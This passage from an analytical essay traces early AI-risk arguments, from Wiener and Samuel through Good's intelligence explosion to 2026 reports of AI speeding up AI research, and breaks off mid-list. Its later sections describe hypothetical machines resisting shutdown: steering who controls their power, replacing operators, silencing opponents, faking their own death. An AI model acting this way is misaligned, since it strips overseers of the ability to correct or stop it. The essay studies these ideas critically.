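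Samuel also tried a version of the program that memorized positions, and by 1959 it had stored about 53,000 of them with their scores. It soon learned to imitate master players in its opening moves. The version that adjusted its weights never learned to play conventionally, but it played the middle game well.

These results support Wiener's claim that a learning machine can surprise its maker. But Wiener goes too far when he writes that such machines escape from their maker's "completely effective control". Samuel could still correct or stop his program, although he could not predict what it would do. He usually gave it about thirty seconds a move, and he could restore an earlier set of weights by hand whenever learning seemed to have gone wrong. When the first series was erratic, he made four important changes before starting the second.

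The program's victories over Samuel were also modest. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book on the same themes, Wiener conceded that Samuel was no expert at checkers and could beat the program again after a little more instruction and practice. Wiener thought it still mattered that the program had won consistently for a while, because Samuel should have had no difficulty defeating it if he had foreseen all of its new habits.

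### Why a switch is not enough

Wiener allowed that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they could build. But working out what a machine had done might take longer than the machine took to do it, perhaps by years or generations. Criticism that comes after the task is finished cannot prevent the damage. He gave the example of a driver who sees a wall but reacts too slowly to avoid hitting it.

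Wiener used two medical conditions to explain the difference between information and power. A paralysed patient cannot move his muscles, while a patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because he doesn't receive information about his body's position. The owner of a fast machine may be like the second patient, with a working switch but no way of knowing, until it is too late, that he should use it.

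Wiener's most original contribution to the argument was that people can fail to stop a machine even when they are able to and the machine does not resist. Butler and Turing had considered whether people are able to stop machines at all. Butler asked whether people could do without them, and Turing briefly considered turning off the power.

Some of Wiener's examples support his point about speed better than others. In one, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because he fills his stores with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner failed to get the information he needed, but the machine's speed was not the reason, since he had six months to check his stock.

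The sorcerer's apprentice fits worse, because the boy in Goethe's poem can see the water rising and knows exactly what needs to happen, but cannot stop his broom. In Wiener's medical terms, he is paralysed rather than ataxic. Wiener drew a slightly different lesson about time from the story, that the boy might have drowned before finding the right charm if he had needed to search his master's books for it.

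The broom and the factory are much better examples of badly stated purposes than of the danger of speed. To show that speed matters, Wiener needed an example in which the damage is complete before anybody can react, and he used nuclear war.

### The purpose put into the machine

Wiener thought it quite likely that armies would use learning machines to decide when to launch their weapons. Samuel's program learned by playing many games, but a machine could not learn nuclear war that way, because the wars needed to teach it would probably wipe out humanity first. Weapons would also change too quickly for old experience to be much use. The machine would therefore have to learn from a war game, and someone would have to define what counted as winning.

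Suppose the rules award ten points for every enemy base destroyed and subtract one for every city lost at home. A plan that destroys eight bases and loses fifty cities scores 30, while one that destroys two bases and loses no cities scores 20. A machine that plays to win will choose the first plan, following its instructions perfectly. Wiener warned that such a machine could win "a nominal victory on points" at the cost of national survival. In the later book he added that it might sacrifice its own side entirely unless the programmer had included survival in the definition of victory.

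Wiener gave two reasons in *God and Golem, Inc.* why somebody might leave that out. First, no two sides had ever fought each other with atomic weapons, so nobody was an expert in atomic war, and the number of deaths and the damage to society were conjecture. Second, the people who guessed lowest could present themselves as patriots, while generals and missile companies would lose much of their purpose if everybody agreed that such a war made no sense.

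He compared them to the parents in W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", who use a magic charm to wish for £200. They receive it as compensation after their son dies in an accident at the factory where he works. They had not thought to make his survival a condition of the wish. According to Freethink, Wiener had already cited the story in an unpublished 1949 article for *The New York Times*, where he predicted that machines would do what people asked and not what they ought to have asked.

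People often ask for the wrong thing without ruining themselves. According to Wiener, this is because they usually pursue a goal in stages, compare each result with what they had hoped for, and turn back if they don't like it, so they never have to state the whole goal in advance. If nobody can inspect a machine until it has finished, its owner has to get the goal right at the start. Wiener also thought that weak tools had protected people in the past, because a badly chosen purpose did limited harm when nobody could carry it out fully.

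Engineers had proposed fail-safe devices as a remedy. For example, a pump that empties itself when it breaks down does much less harm than one that explodes. Wiener thought such devices legitimate and useful but insufficient, because an engineer can design them only against dangers he has already recognised.

There are two good objections to this part of Wiener's argument. The less serious is that only a stupid machine would be so literal, since an intelligent one would realise that the factory owner wanted bottles he could sell. But a machine can know what the owner wants without acting on it. If it chooses whatever action produces the most bottles, it will go on producing them even if it has a full record of the owner's complaints. Wiener made a similar point when he wrote that a machine built to pursue goals may not pursue ours unless its designers have made it do so.

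The stronger objection is that people can correct a badly stated purpose by trial and error, which is how Samuel improved his program. Losing a game of checkers does no harm, and even when a bottle manufacturer goes bankrupt, other manufacturers can learn to watch their stock. Wiener's conclusion applies fully only where people cannot undo the first serious mistake. Nuclear war is such a case, but he gave no reason to think that most tasks people would hand over to machines were like it.

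Wiener suggested keeping people involved when nobody could write down the goal. He doubted that linguists would produce adequate formal rules for good translation in the foreseeable future, so he proposed that a human expert correct the machine's attempts, as a teacher corrects a pupil, or choose among several versions of each sentence. He wanted doctors to stay involved in diagnosis for the same reason, and thought that a medical machine with a closed, permanent policy would sooner or later cause many deaths.

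This is a sensible answer for translation, where the expert can take her time, but it works much less well for the machines that worried Wiener most. A person who has to approve every action slows the machine to human speed, and an army that wants to launch before its enemy does has a strong reason to remove that person.

### The intelligent slave

So far the argument is a reason to fear accidents but not takeover, because the bottle factory's owner can still shut it down. Wiener returned to Butler's fear of takeover by comparing machines to slaves.

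Wiener thought that a master wants his slave to be both intelligent enough to help him and completely obedient, but cannot fully have both. He argued that a clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes. Wiener expected the dominance of machines that Butler had foreseen to come nearer as machines worked at "a higher and higher psychological level".

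Unlike the argument from speed, this comparison depends on machines becoming more intelligent. It is also weaker, because a Greek philosopher had wishes of his own before anybody enslaved him, and presumably wanted to be free, while a machine need not have such wishes. If intelligence and obedience conflict only because intelligent people have other plans, the comparison gives little reason to expect the same conflict in machines.

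A more charitable reading of the argument does not depend on what the slave wants. A master who cannot follow his slave's reasoning has to take the slave's advice on trust, so the slave ends up making the decisions even if he only wants to serve. Butler similarly claimed that people would lose control by depending on machines.

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener called the kind of people who would allow this to happen "gadget worshipers". He said machines appealed to them as subordinates that never talk back. He suspected that they also wanted to avoid responsibility for terrible decisions by leaving them to a machine they could not fully understand but presumed to be objective. He compared this to loading some of a firing squad's rifles with blanks. Wiener admitted that this motive was hard to establish in any particular case, and he offered no evidence of how common it was.

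### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. He knew the program Wiener had relied on better than anyone, and he thought Wiener had misunderstood what it showed. His central argument, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, was that a machine is not a genie, that it "does not possess a will", and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. Freethink's version of that sentence includes the phrase "Wiener, to the contrary".

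Samuel then argued that the intentions a machine seems to have are either ones the programmer specified in advance or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from those by rules the programmer also specified. The machine can do nothing until somebody has told it how to proceed. Anyone who denies this, he argued, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

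Samuel's reply succeeds against part of what Wiener wrote. If a machine has no will, it doesn't wish for freedom, and the comparison with a slave loses much of its force. Wiener had also given Samuel reason to mention genies. One of his examples of magic that follows instructions too literally was the tale from the *Arabian Nights* in which a fisherman frees a genie from a jar and finds that the genie has vowed to kill him. That genie is resentful rather than literal-minded, and a machine without a will cannot be resentful.

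But the bottle factory doesn't need a will to bankrupt its owner, and the machine doesn't need one to win a war on points. So we don't have to choose between believing in magic and believing that people are mechanical. Wiener could agree that machines have no will, leave open whether people have one, and still expect machines to do harm.

Samuel also conceded more than he seems to have noticed when he used the phrase "subsidiary intentions". In his 1959 article, he explained that the purpose of his checkers program was to win, and that features such as mobility served as intermediate goals. He gave the program a list of features he thought were relevant to the game, without knowing how important each one was or even whether it was good or bad, and the program worked that out. It derived its subsidiary intentions by Samuel's rules, as he said, but he could not have written those intentions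 down beforehand.

Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Much later, in comments in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* on one of Wiener's more hopeful papers, he still contrasted that paper with the 1960 article.

### Caused, foreseen and wanted

Much of the disagreement comes from the sentence "nothing comes out that was not put in". It can mean that the programmer caused, foresaw, or wanted everything the machine does.

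Samuel's case is strongest if he means that the programmer caused the machine's behavior. Every move his program made followed from its instructions and its record of play. But the programmer was not the only cause. Wiener pointed out that a learning machine gets part of its playing personality from its opponents, so the same program would become a different player after a month against different people. Samuel could answer that he wrote the rules for learning from those opponents. Wiener could accept this, because a machine can do enormous damage even when its actions result from a chain of causes that starts with its programmer.

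If the sentence means "foreseen", it is false, as Samuel's own experience with checkers shows. Wiener's argument depends on its being false, because a programmer who could predict everything his machine would do could check the whole plan at his own pace before switching it on, and the machine's speed would no longer matter.

Wiener's argument also requires that machines sometimes do things their programmers don't want. Programmers can prevent the unwanted results they foresee, and some unforeseen results are welcome, such as a good checkers move that the programmer would never have found. The danger comes from results that are both unforeseen and unwanted, which Samuel's argument does not rule out. Samuel wrote that a machine's intentions are those its programmer specified, but people can specify something they don't want, as the parents in Jacobs's story did.

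Samuel's 1959 article contains two examples of how this could happen in a program that learns. In one, his checkers program treated having more pieces than its opponent as an advantage. Samuel wrote that if somebody reversed the sign of that term, the program would play "give-away" checkers, trying to lose its pieces, and would only get better at it with practice. If a programmer had reversed the sign by accident, learning would not reveal the mistake, because the program would be improving at the task the programmer had unintentionally set.

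The other example is in a footnote. The program adjusted its weights so that its score for a position would agree with the score it got by looking further ahead. Samuel noticed that it might achieve this with features that had nothing to do with good play, such as the number of squares on the board. A checkerboard always has 64 squares, so scores based on that number would always agree, and the program would have no errors to correct even though it hadn't learned to play well.

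These examples support Wiener's claim that a machine can satisfy its instructions without serving the purpose behind them. They also show why Samuel was not alarmed. He saw both problems himself and solved them by fixing the sign of the piece count and preventing the program from removing it. That was easy in checkers because the rules determine who has won. Wiener recognised this, and wrote that the trouble would come with activities whose success depends on human judgment, since that judgment is much harder to reduce to formal rules.

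Samuel was also right that if a machine pursues a badly chosen purpose, the fault lies with whoever chose it. Wiener would have agreed, since he spent much of his book criticising people who misuse machines. But the mistake could still bankrupt or kill a manufacturer, whoever was to blame.

### The saying wears thin

Other researchers were losing patience with the idea that a computer does only what somebody programs it to do. In 1962 Good called it a cliché that he had often heard at meetings about computers, usually followed by "except when it goes wrong". He thought it had been useful for explaining early machines to beginners. He noted that those machines went wrong very often, and that their errors never produced anything intelligent. But he thought the saying had "begun to wear thin" now that programs could play draughts and prove elementary theorems.

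In a 1959 paper, Good proposed that people would tend to say a machine had made a "judgment" when it reached a decision whose logic its designers and programmers did not fully understand. He expected such judgments to come from reinforcement (training by reward and punishment). Wiener regarded this lack of understanding as a danger, but in that passage Good treated it as something to expect from a machine that could judge for itself.

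In *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas*, Minsky (1967) wrote that the saying was perfectly true in one sense and absolutely false in another. He thought people had confused the form of a program with its content. A programmer has to follow the grammar of a programming language exactly, but may still not know exactly what the program will do. Minsky added that long before computers existed, people had said the same thing about the Devil, who could only appear to be creative.

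One of Minsky's examples was a program for a puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two people. The cannibals eat any missionaries they outnumber. Warren Teitelman, who wrote the program, could not simply tell it to avoid positions with more cannibals than missionaries on one bank, because cannibals on a bank with no missionaries have nobody to eat. He had to add more careful advice. Minsky pointed out that some other change to the program might prevent it from using that advice in certain situations, "and someone might get eaten anyway", in which case the programmer would have to guess why.

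Minsky was defending programming as a flexible medium, and he drew no warning about control from the example. But he expected the problem to grow. Computers that several people could use at once would allow many programmers to add advice to the same program, each testing it on different cases. The program might become more effective while none of them understood all of it, or it might get worse and nobody would be able to repair it. He thought the real trouble with saying that a program does only what its programmer told it to do was that "there isn't any one programmer."

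Samuel had done most of the detailed work on the checkers program himself, so when it played badly he knew where to look for the cause. If Minsky was right about how people would write large programs, fewer and fewer programmers would know their programs that well.

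## Good's argument that machines would design better machines

Samuel's checkers program changed its own weights but not the rules by which it learned. When those rules worked badly, Samuel rewrote them. Good thought that a sufficiently capable machine would do this work too, and that progress would then be faster than ever before. Campbell had only told stories about this, but Good gave reasons for it in papers of 1959, 1962 and 1965. By then the mathematician John von Neumann had already answered one obvious objection.

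### Von Neumann's threshold

One objection to Good's argument is that no machine can build anything better than itself, but living things are evidence against this. Animals have offspring as complicated as themselves, and evolution has produced complicated organisms from simple ones. Von Neumann explained in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1948) why people find the objection plausible. A machine that builds another must in some way contain a complete description of it, along with whatever it needs to read the description and carry it out, so the builder should always be more complicated than the product.

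To show how this can happen, von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a reservoir of about a dozen kinds of spare parts. One unit builds whatever a set of instructions describes, and another copies instructions without carrying them out. A control unit directs the first unit to build a new machine and the second to copy the instructions, then puts the copied instructions inside the new machine and releases it. If the instructions describe the whole assembly, the machine builds a working copy of itself. If they also describe an extra device, the machine builds that too. A chance change to that part of the instructions alters the device in every later copy without stopping the copies from reproducing.

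Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain level of complication can make only simpler machines, while machines above it can make their equals or superiors. In 1949 lectures at the University of Illinois, quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he added that above this threshold the process "can become explosive", with each machine producing others ["of higher potentialities than itself"]. He guessed that the threshold lay in the millions of parts.

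This result refutes the objection in principle, but it supports Good's argument less than it seems to. Von Neumann's machine copies its instructions without understanding them or trying to improve them. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* interprets his threshold as the minimum complexity for evolution by natural selection, in which improvements come from chance changes that survive. That can take a very long time. *AI Risk & Opportunity* accordingly lists the 1948 lecture only as a precursor to Good's idea.

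Von Neumann's friend Stanislaw Ulam also recalled a conversation with him about technology approaching "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who quoted the remark in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), thought von Neumann was still thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman minds.

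### From a small lizard to Newton

In a 1951 review of a book by Hartree, Good wrote that a machine would probably pass from being a man's intellectual inferior to his superior when it could do its own programming. He went further in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the text of a lecture he had given at an IBM laboratory in December 1958.

The lecture is mostly about artificial nerve cells, but it also distinguishes two kinds of learning. Ordinary learning improves a machine's procedure, while "learning of type II" improves the method by which the machine changes its procedure. The checkers program did only ordinary learning.

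On the last page, Good supposed that somebody had built a good enough machine, perhaps for $100 million, and set it to design a better one. He wrote that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". People would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. Good thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", but he did not explain how.

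Good also expected the change to be abrupt. He thought a mechanical brain would not be much use until it was close to a "critical size", so there would be only a short time between having no very good machine and having a great many. He therefore argued that researchers should work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because partial successes would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

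In 1962 Good described a route to the first such machine. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about the last million came after our ancestors took human form. He inferred that the main difficulty was to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, and one with that of a baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good used "explosive" to describe development far faster than had ever occurred in any science, and thought medicine might make giant strides every month.

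The time evolution took over each stage is a poor guide to how much work that stage requires, because evolution was not directed at producing mathematicians. In 1959 Good called evolution "extremely wasteful and blind". The small gap between an ordinary baby and Newton is better evidence, because their brains were about the same size and presumably built on the same plan.

### The inference of 1965

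Good's best-known version appeared in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The writer James Barrat, in an extract from his book on Gizmodo, calls the central passage a "simple and elegant proof". It is short enough to set out in full:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can, by definition, "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
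3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

By definition, the machine designs better machines than people do, but the third step requires it to design a machine better than itself, which the definition does not guarantee.

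The philosopher David Chalmers later closed this gap. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. But the machine is better at design than people are, so it can design something better than their best machine, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor and to each machine after that. Chalmers added the condition that each machine actually does what it can.

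Even with this repair, the fourth step does not follow. Suppose people build a machine that scores 100 on some scale of intelligence. It designs one that scores 110, which designs one that scores 115, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, but none reaches 120. For an explosion, the gains must also stay large and come quickly, and the definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not guarantee that they will.

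Good also responded to a science fiction story he had read, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could instead improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. This reply works if the machine cares only about its job, but a machine that cares about its goals might be just as wary of turning itself into something that no longer shared them.

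B. V. Bowden raised the other doubt. He said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that one costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent. His reply depends on this estimate, but he gave no calculation to support it.

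### Survival and docility

People who quote the passage often leave out the first sentence of Good's paper, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." They also often leave out his condition that the machine be docile. Chalmers, for example, ended his quotation immediately before that condition.

The opening sentence makes the paper an argument for building the machine soon. Good gave little support for that sentence. He wrote that the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that it might solve problems created "by microbes and men". That would make the machine valuable, but people might survive without it, and Good did not estimate how likely extinction was if nobody built one. By 1998 he had changed his mind about the opening sentence.

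Good tried to estimate the machine's value. An economist had put John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at £100,000 million or more. Good took this as his unit and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", or a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". The value could be negative because the human race might become redundant. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a keynes in funding, and remarked that even this might be hard to obtain "without first building the machine!"

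The two omitted parts have different implications for when to build the machine. Delay is dangerous if survival depends on having it early, but if a good outcome depends on docility, there is a reason to wait until somebody knows how to make a machine docile. Good did not weigh these considerations against each other.

### How quickly the steps would follow

The speed of an explosion depends on how much faster each new machine works and how much harder each redesign is. As an illustration that is not Good's own, suppose the first redesign takes 2 years, each new machine works twice as fast as the last, and each redesign is *h* times as hard as the one before. Each redesign then takes *h*/2 times as long as the previous one.

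| Difficulty of each redesign | First | Second | Third | Fourth | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harder (*h* = 1) | 2 years | 1 year | 0.5 years | 0.25 years | 3.75 years |
| Twice as hard (*h* = 2) | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 8 years |
| Three times as hard (*h* = 3) | 2 years | 3 years | 4.5 years | 6.75 years | 16.25 years |

If the redesigns get no harder, the total time never reaches 4 years, however many redesigns there are. Something outside the model would have to stop the process, since no factory can build a machine instantly. Ray Solomonoff, an AI researcher, published an argument much like this in 1985. He noted that computers double in speed at regular intervals, and asked what would happen once computers did the work that produced the doubling.

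If each redesign is twice as hard as the last, every redesign takes 2 years and doubles the machines' speed. After 20 years they are 1,024 times as fast. That may not be an "explosion", but the machines would certainly outpace people. If each redesign is three times as hard as the last (*h* = 3), the machines keep improving, but more and more slowly, and ten redesigns take about 227 years.

Good's premises do not determine the value of *h*. He could reply that later machines would be better thinkers as well as faster ones, so the model understates their advantage. But those machines would also start from better designs, in which the easy improvements may already have been made.

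### Ceilings and bottlenecks

In 1962, Good considered whether machine intelligence might have a limit. Machines might turn out to be merely "fantastically useful" for retrieving information. They might also translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but mostly without the inspiration of gifted people. In a note, he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would become "mentally unbalanced", much as a business or a country can be too large. This might explain why people are not more intelligent.

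He preferred other explanations. A larger head might make a person top-heavy, for instance, and a taller body would strain the bones. These limits don't apply to machines, so the size of human brains is a poor reason to expect a ceiling near the human level. Good thought it "odds on" that there was no such ceiling. If there was one, he hoped that specially bred human geniuses might find a way to raise it.

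Even if there is a limit to how intelligent machines can become, they could still far surpass people, unless that limit is close to human ability.

An editor of the 1962 volume added a different objection in brackets after Good's essay. Some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them. The editor's example was psychical research. A better one is working out, for every possible program, whether the program will ever stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no machine can do this, and more intelligence does not help. But the objection matters to Good's argument only if designing better machines is also intractable, and a designer needs only one improvement that works, not a method that works for every possible program.

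Diminishing returns are a more serious difficulty, because they could slow progress even without an absolute barrier. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding argues that people have always used their most advanced tools to build the next ones, so machines that build machines are less novel than they appear. He doubts that human programmers are the main constraint on progress, because even with a million times as many agents writing software, progress would soon depend on producing hardware and energy.

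If every redesign also needs six months of factory work that no amount of thinking can shorten, the steps in the top row of the illustration become 2.5, 1.5, 1 and 0.75 years, and they approach six months instead of zero. Progress is still very fast, but there is a limit to how quickly one redesign can follow another. Good had a partial answer. He wanted the machine to design a more economical successor, and a design that gets more from the same hardware does not have to wait for a factory. How far such savings can go is an empirical question that neither Good nor Vinding settles.

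*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* argues that intelligence and evolution both rely on "dumb luck" for anything truly new, and that improving intelligence requires such discoveries. That may be right, but more attempts make a lucky discovery more likely, and a fast machine can try many more ideas than a person, at least where trying one does not require a slow or expensive experiment.

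### Whether an explosion means losing control

An intelligence explosion is a rapid improvement in machines' intelligence, and it does not entail loss of control. People could still control machines far more intelligent than themselves if the machines were docile, meaning that they accepted control and helped people keep it. People could also lose control without an explosion, since Wiener's war machine could do irreparable harm without improving at all.

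To conclude that machines able to design better machines would escape human control, one must also argue that they would not be docile. Good did not argue this in his 1965 paper, where he left docility as a condition that might or might not hold. In 1970 he first considered whether people could switch such a machine off.

His condition is awkward because it relies on the machine to tell people how to control it, and they can trust its advice only if it is already docile. Otherwise it could give a convincing wrong answer, and people far less intelligent than the machine might not find the mistake. Its builders would have to make it docile before they asked. Good expected them to educate it by reward and punishment, like a child, but he discussed this as a way to make the machine intelligent.

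The machine's successors would also have to be docile. Good admitted he could not guess what principles later machines would use, since ultraintelligent machines would design them all. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that each redesign has a 99 per cent chance of preserving docility. Docility would then have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting through ten redesigns and about a 37 per cent chance of lasting through a hundred. These figures may be too pessimistic, because a docile machine would presumably try to make its successor docile, and would be better at it than people are.

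Good was sometimes casual about who would control the machines. In 1962 he imagined that the first two such machines, one American and one Russian, would meet at a summit conference and "presumably decide" to join into a single machine. He called this a possible route to world government. He was at least half joking, but machines that made this decision themselves would hardly be under either government's control.

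An intelligence explosion would weaken the best reply to Wiener, which is that people can correct a badly stated purpose by trial and error. Trial and error takes time, and it works only while the latest machine resembles the one people have learned to manage. If the machines change completely within a few years, people may have very few chances to learn from their mistakes. Good's wish for a longer transition makes most sense as a response to this problem.

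### The dates Good gave

In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until sometime between about 1972 and 1989. The guess assumed that somebody would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he guessed, "for what it is worth", that the intelligence explosion would happen in 1978. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

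Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built in the twentieth century, but nobody built one. This counts heavily against his sense of how hard the first machine would be to build, especially his belief that little separated a machine with a lizard's intelligence from one with Newton's. It also gives some reason to distrust his other guesses about cost, including the one he used against Bowden.

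Good claimed that if people built an ultraintelligent machine, an intelligence explosion would follow. No such machine had been built by 1978 or by the end of the century, so his forecast was wrong, but his claim about what would follow was never tested. The failed forecast is therefore neither a reason to reject that claim nor evidence for it.

Some of Good's technical guesses have proved more accurate than his dates. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a very large artificial neural network with many parts working at once, to handle ordinary language very well, and to learn partly by reinforcement. That is a fair description of the leading AI systems of 2026. He also suggested connecting the artificial neurons by tiny radio transmitters, which proved unnecessary.

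### AI systems doing AI research in 2026

People can now begin to test Good's claim that machines would speed up the design of machines. The complete process, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help, is usually called recursive self-improvement. In September 2026, Barrett reported in *AI is now building its own successor* that leading laboratories had made two disclosures in one week about AI's growing part in building its next version.

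Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's engineers were shipping 8 times as much code per quarter, on average, as they had from 2021 to 2025. The company was also delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Anthropic said that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for and might increase the risk of people losing control of AI systems.

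Favaro and Clark, who wrote the piece, report that an engineer could give Anthropic's model Claude a loosely specified problem and let it find the method, but the engineer still supplied the goal. In research, they say, Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. Deciding which experiments are worth doing is a different skill, which machines would also need for Good's argument to hold.

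Favaro and Clark also report that the length of the tasks AI systems can reliably complete, measured by how long they take a person, had been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours a year after that. These three examples do not themselves show acceleration, since the length grew about 22-fold in the first year and 8-fold in the second.

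The most direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which assessed research at Anthropic in November 2026. Mowshowitz summarises its findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It concluded that AI systems doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration. It found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent progress from accelerating further.

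That last finding bears on the value of *h* in the illustration, because it suggests that the difficulty of redesigning the systems has not so far grown faster than their usefulness. But it covers one company over a fairly short period, and returns can diminish later. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that the remaining human tasks, such as choosing goals, will be as easy to automate as writing code has been.

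The pace of progress has also increased less than the amount of code, doubling while the code grew eightfold. The two figures use different baselines and come from different months, so the comparison is rough, but it fits Vinding's suspicion that programmers are not the only bottleneck. A doubling is still a large effect, and it is evidence against the view that machines would contribute nothing to their own design.

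These systems sped up AI research before any met Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. He had expected mechanical brains to be of little use until they were near the critical size, and then to improve almost at once. Instead, people have had several years of useful machines that are not ultraintelligent. Good had hoped that work on ordinary computers would provide this longer transition.

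## Whether people could switch the machine off or decline to build it

A longer transition helps only if people can use the extra time. They could make sure that somebody is always ready to switch the machine off, or they could decide not to build it. Neither safeguard seems to require a docile machine, but the early writers found serious problems with both.

### Cutting the power

Turing made the remark Wilks quotes, about turning off the power "at strategic moments", in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, his BBC talk of May 1951. He raised this possibility only as a concession and did not say whether he expected it to work.

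Turning off the power would certainly have worked on the computers of 1951, each of which stood in a known room. But someone has to recognise when to do it, and Wiener later argued that people might recognise this too late. That person must also be willing to do without what the machine provides, and Butler had thought people could no longer do without steam engines. Turing did not discuss who would control the switch, or whether the machine could influence that person.

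In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), a paper in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*, Good wrote that some people had suggested being ready to switch off an ultraintelligent machine's power supply. He replied, in a passage reproduced in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, that the machine could recommend who should operate it and advise paying them well. It could select older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and then replace them with robots. It could arrange for people to ridicule its opponents as "Ludditeniks", and if necessary it would later have them imprisoned or executed.

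Until the last steps, Good's machine only gives advice, and an honest machine might give much of the same advice. For example, well-paid operators probably do better work, and robots can work the night shift without falling asleep. A careful committee could therefore approve each recommendation on its merits and never think that cutting the power was justified.

Fiction had already supplied a cruder version. Arthur C. Clarke's *The Mind of the Machine* (Playboy, 1968) retells a Fredric Brown story in which someone asks a supercomputer whether there is a God. The computer first makes sure that people no longer control its power supply, then answers, "Now there is." Good added an account of how a machine might get the same result through personnel decisions.

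### What Good's scenario assumes

Good's argument depends on the machine preferring to stay on, but he did not explain why it would. Wilks similarly complains that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* revived the subject, never explains where a machine's values would come from or why they should be hostile to people. Wilks thinks it at least as plausible that a machine would admire humanity as its creator, much as religious people have worshipped theirs.

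Good's scenario does not depend on the machine being hostile, however. A machine in charge of Wiener's bottle factory needs electricity to make bottles, so it has a reason to protect the supply if it can plan far enough ahead to see this. A machine devoted to humanity might also conclude that it could do more good by staying on. The machine does not need feelings either. Good pointed out in 1962 that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated, in answer to people who said that machines could not be motivated because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He added that machines might turn out to feel both.

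Still, some intelligent machines might not bother to protect themselves. *Possible Forms of Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1971), a paper about what beings from other solar systems might be like, uses the example of a dog, which eats when hungry, drinks when thirsty, and is content to lie down when it needs nothing. McCarthy could imagine a very intelligent being that likewise solved problems as they came up and otherwise did little. It would have no obvious reason to spend years arranging its own staff. He could also imagine beings driven by curiosity, or by a wish to convert as much of the universe as possible into their own substance, and he thought all of these were possible and stable.

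If McCarthy was right, we cannot tell from a machine's intelligence alone whether it would behave as Good feared. Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of the machines, "just as we should with politicians". But besides watching politicians' motives, people control them by holding elections and by stopping them from choosing the judges in their own trials.

A similar rule might help with machines, because Good's machine has a great deal of access to institutions. Its employers ask its advice about hiring and pay and usually follow it, and it later has influence over public opinion and the courts. A machine that only designs bridges has no such access, and an employer could forbid any machine to advise on who operates it. This rule would block Good's first step as he wrote it, although the machine might get around it by recommending a change in pay or retirement for a whole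 government department.

In 1993, Vinge asked readers to imagine a prisoner shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One hour of the masters' thinking would give the prisoner about 114 years. Vinge argued that over the years the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to release. A machine's owners could refuse all its advice, but then they would get little use from a very expensive machine.

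To cut the power, people would also need to know where the machine is and that it is still running. In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), which *AI Risk & Opportunity* summarises, a program spreads by breaking into other computers and learns to fake its own death so that it can grow in secret.

### Why rival nations might build it anyway

If people cannot rely on the switch, they could refuse to build the machine, as Butler's Erewhonians refused to keep theirs. But the Erewhonians lived in a hidden country and did not have to worry about what their neighbours were building. A passage from 1966 that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes at length argues that large nations would not have this freedom:

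1. Political leaders will realise that people can build machines with superhuman thinking ability, at the cost of a major national effort.
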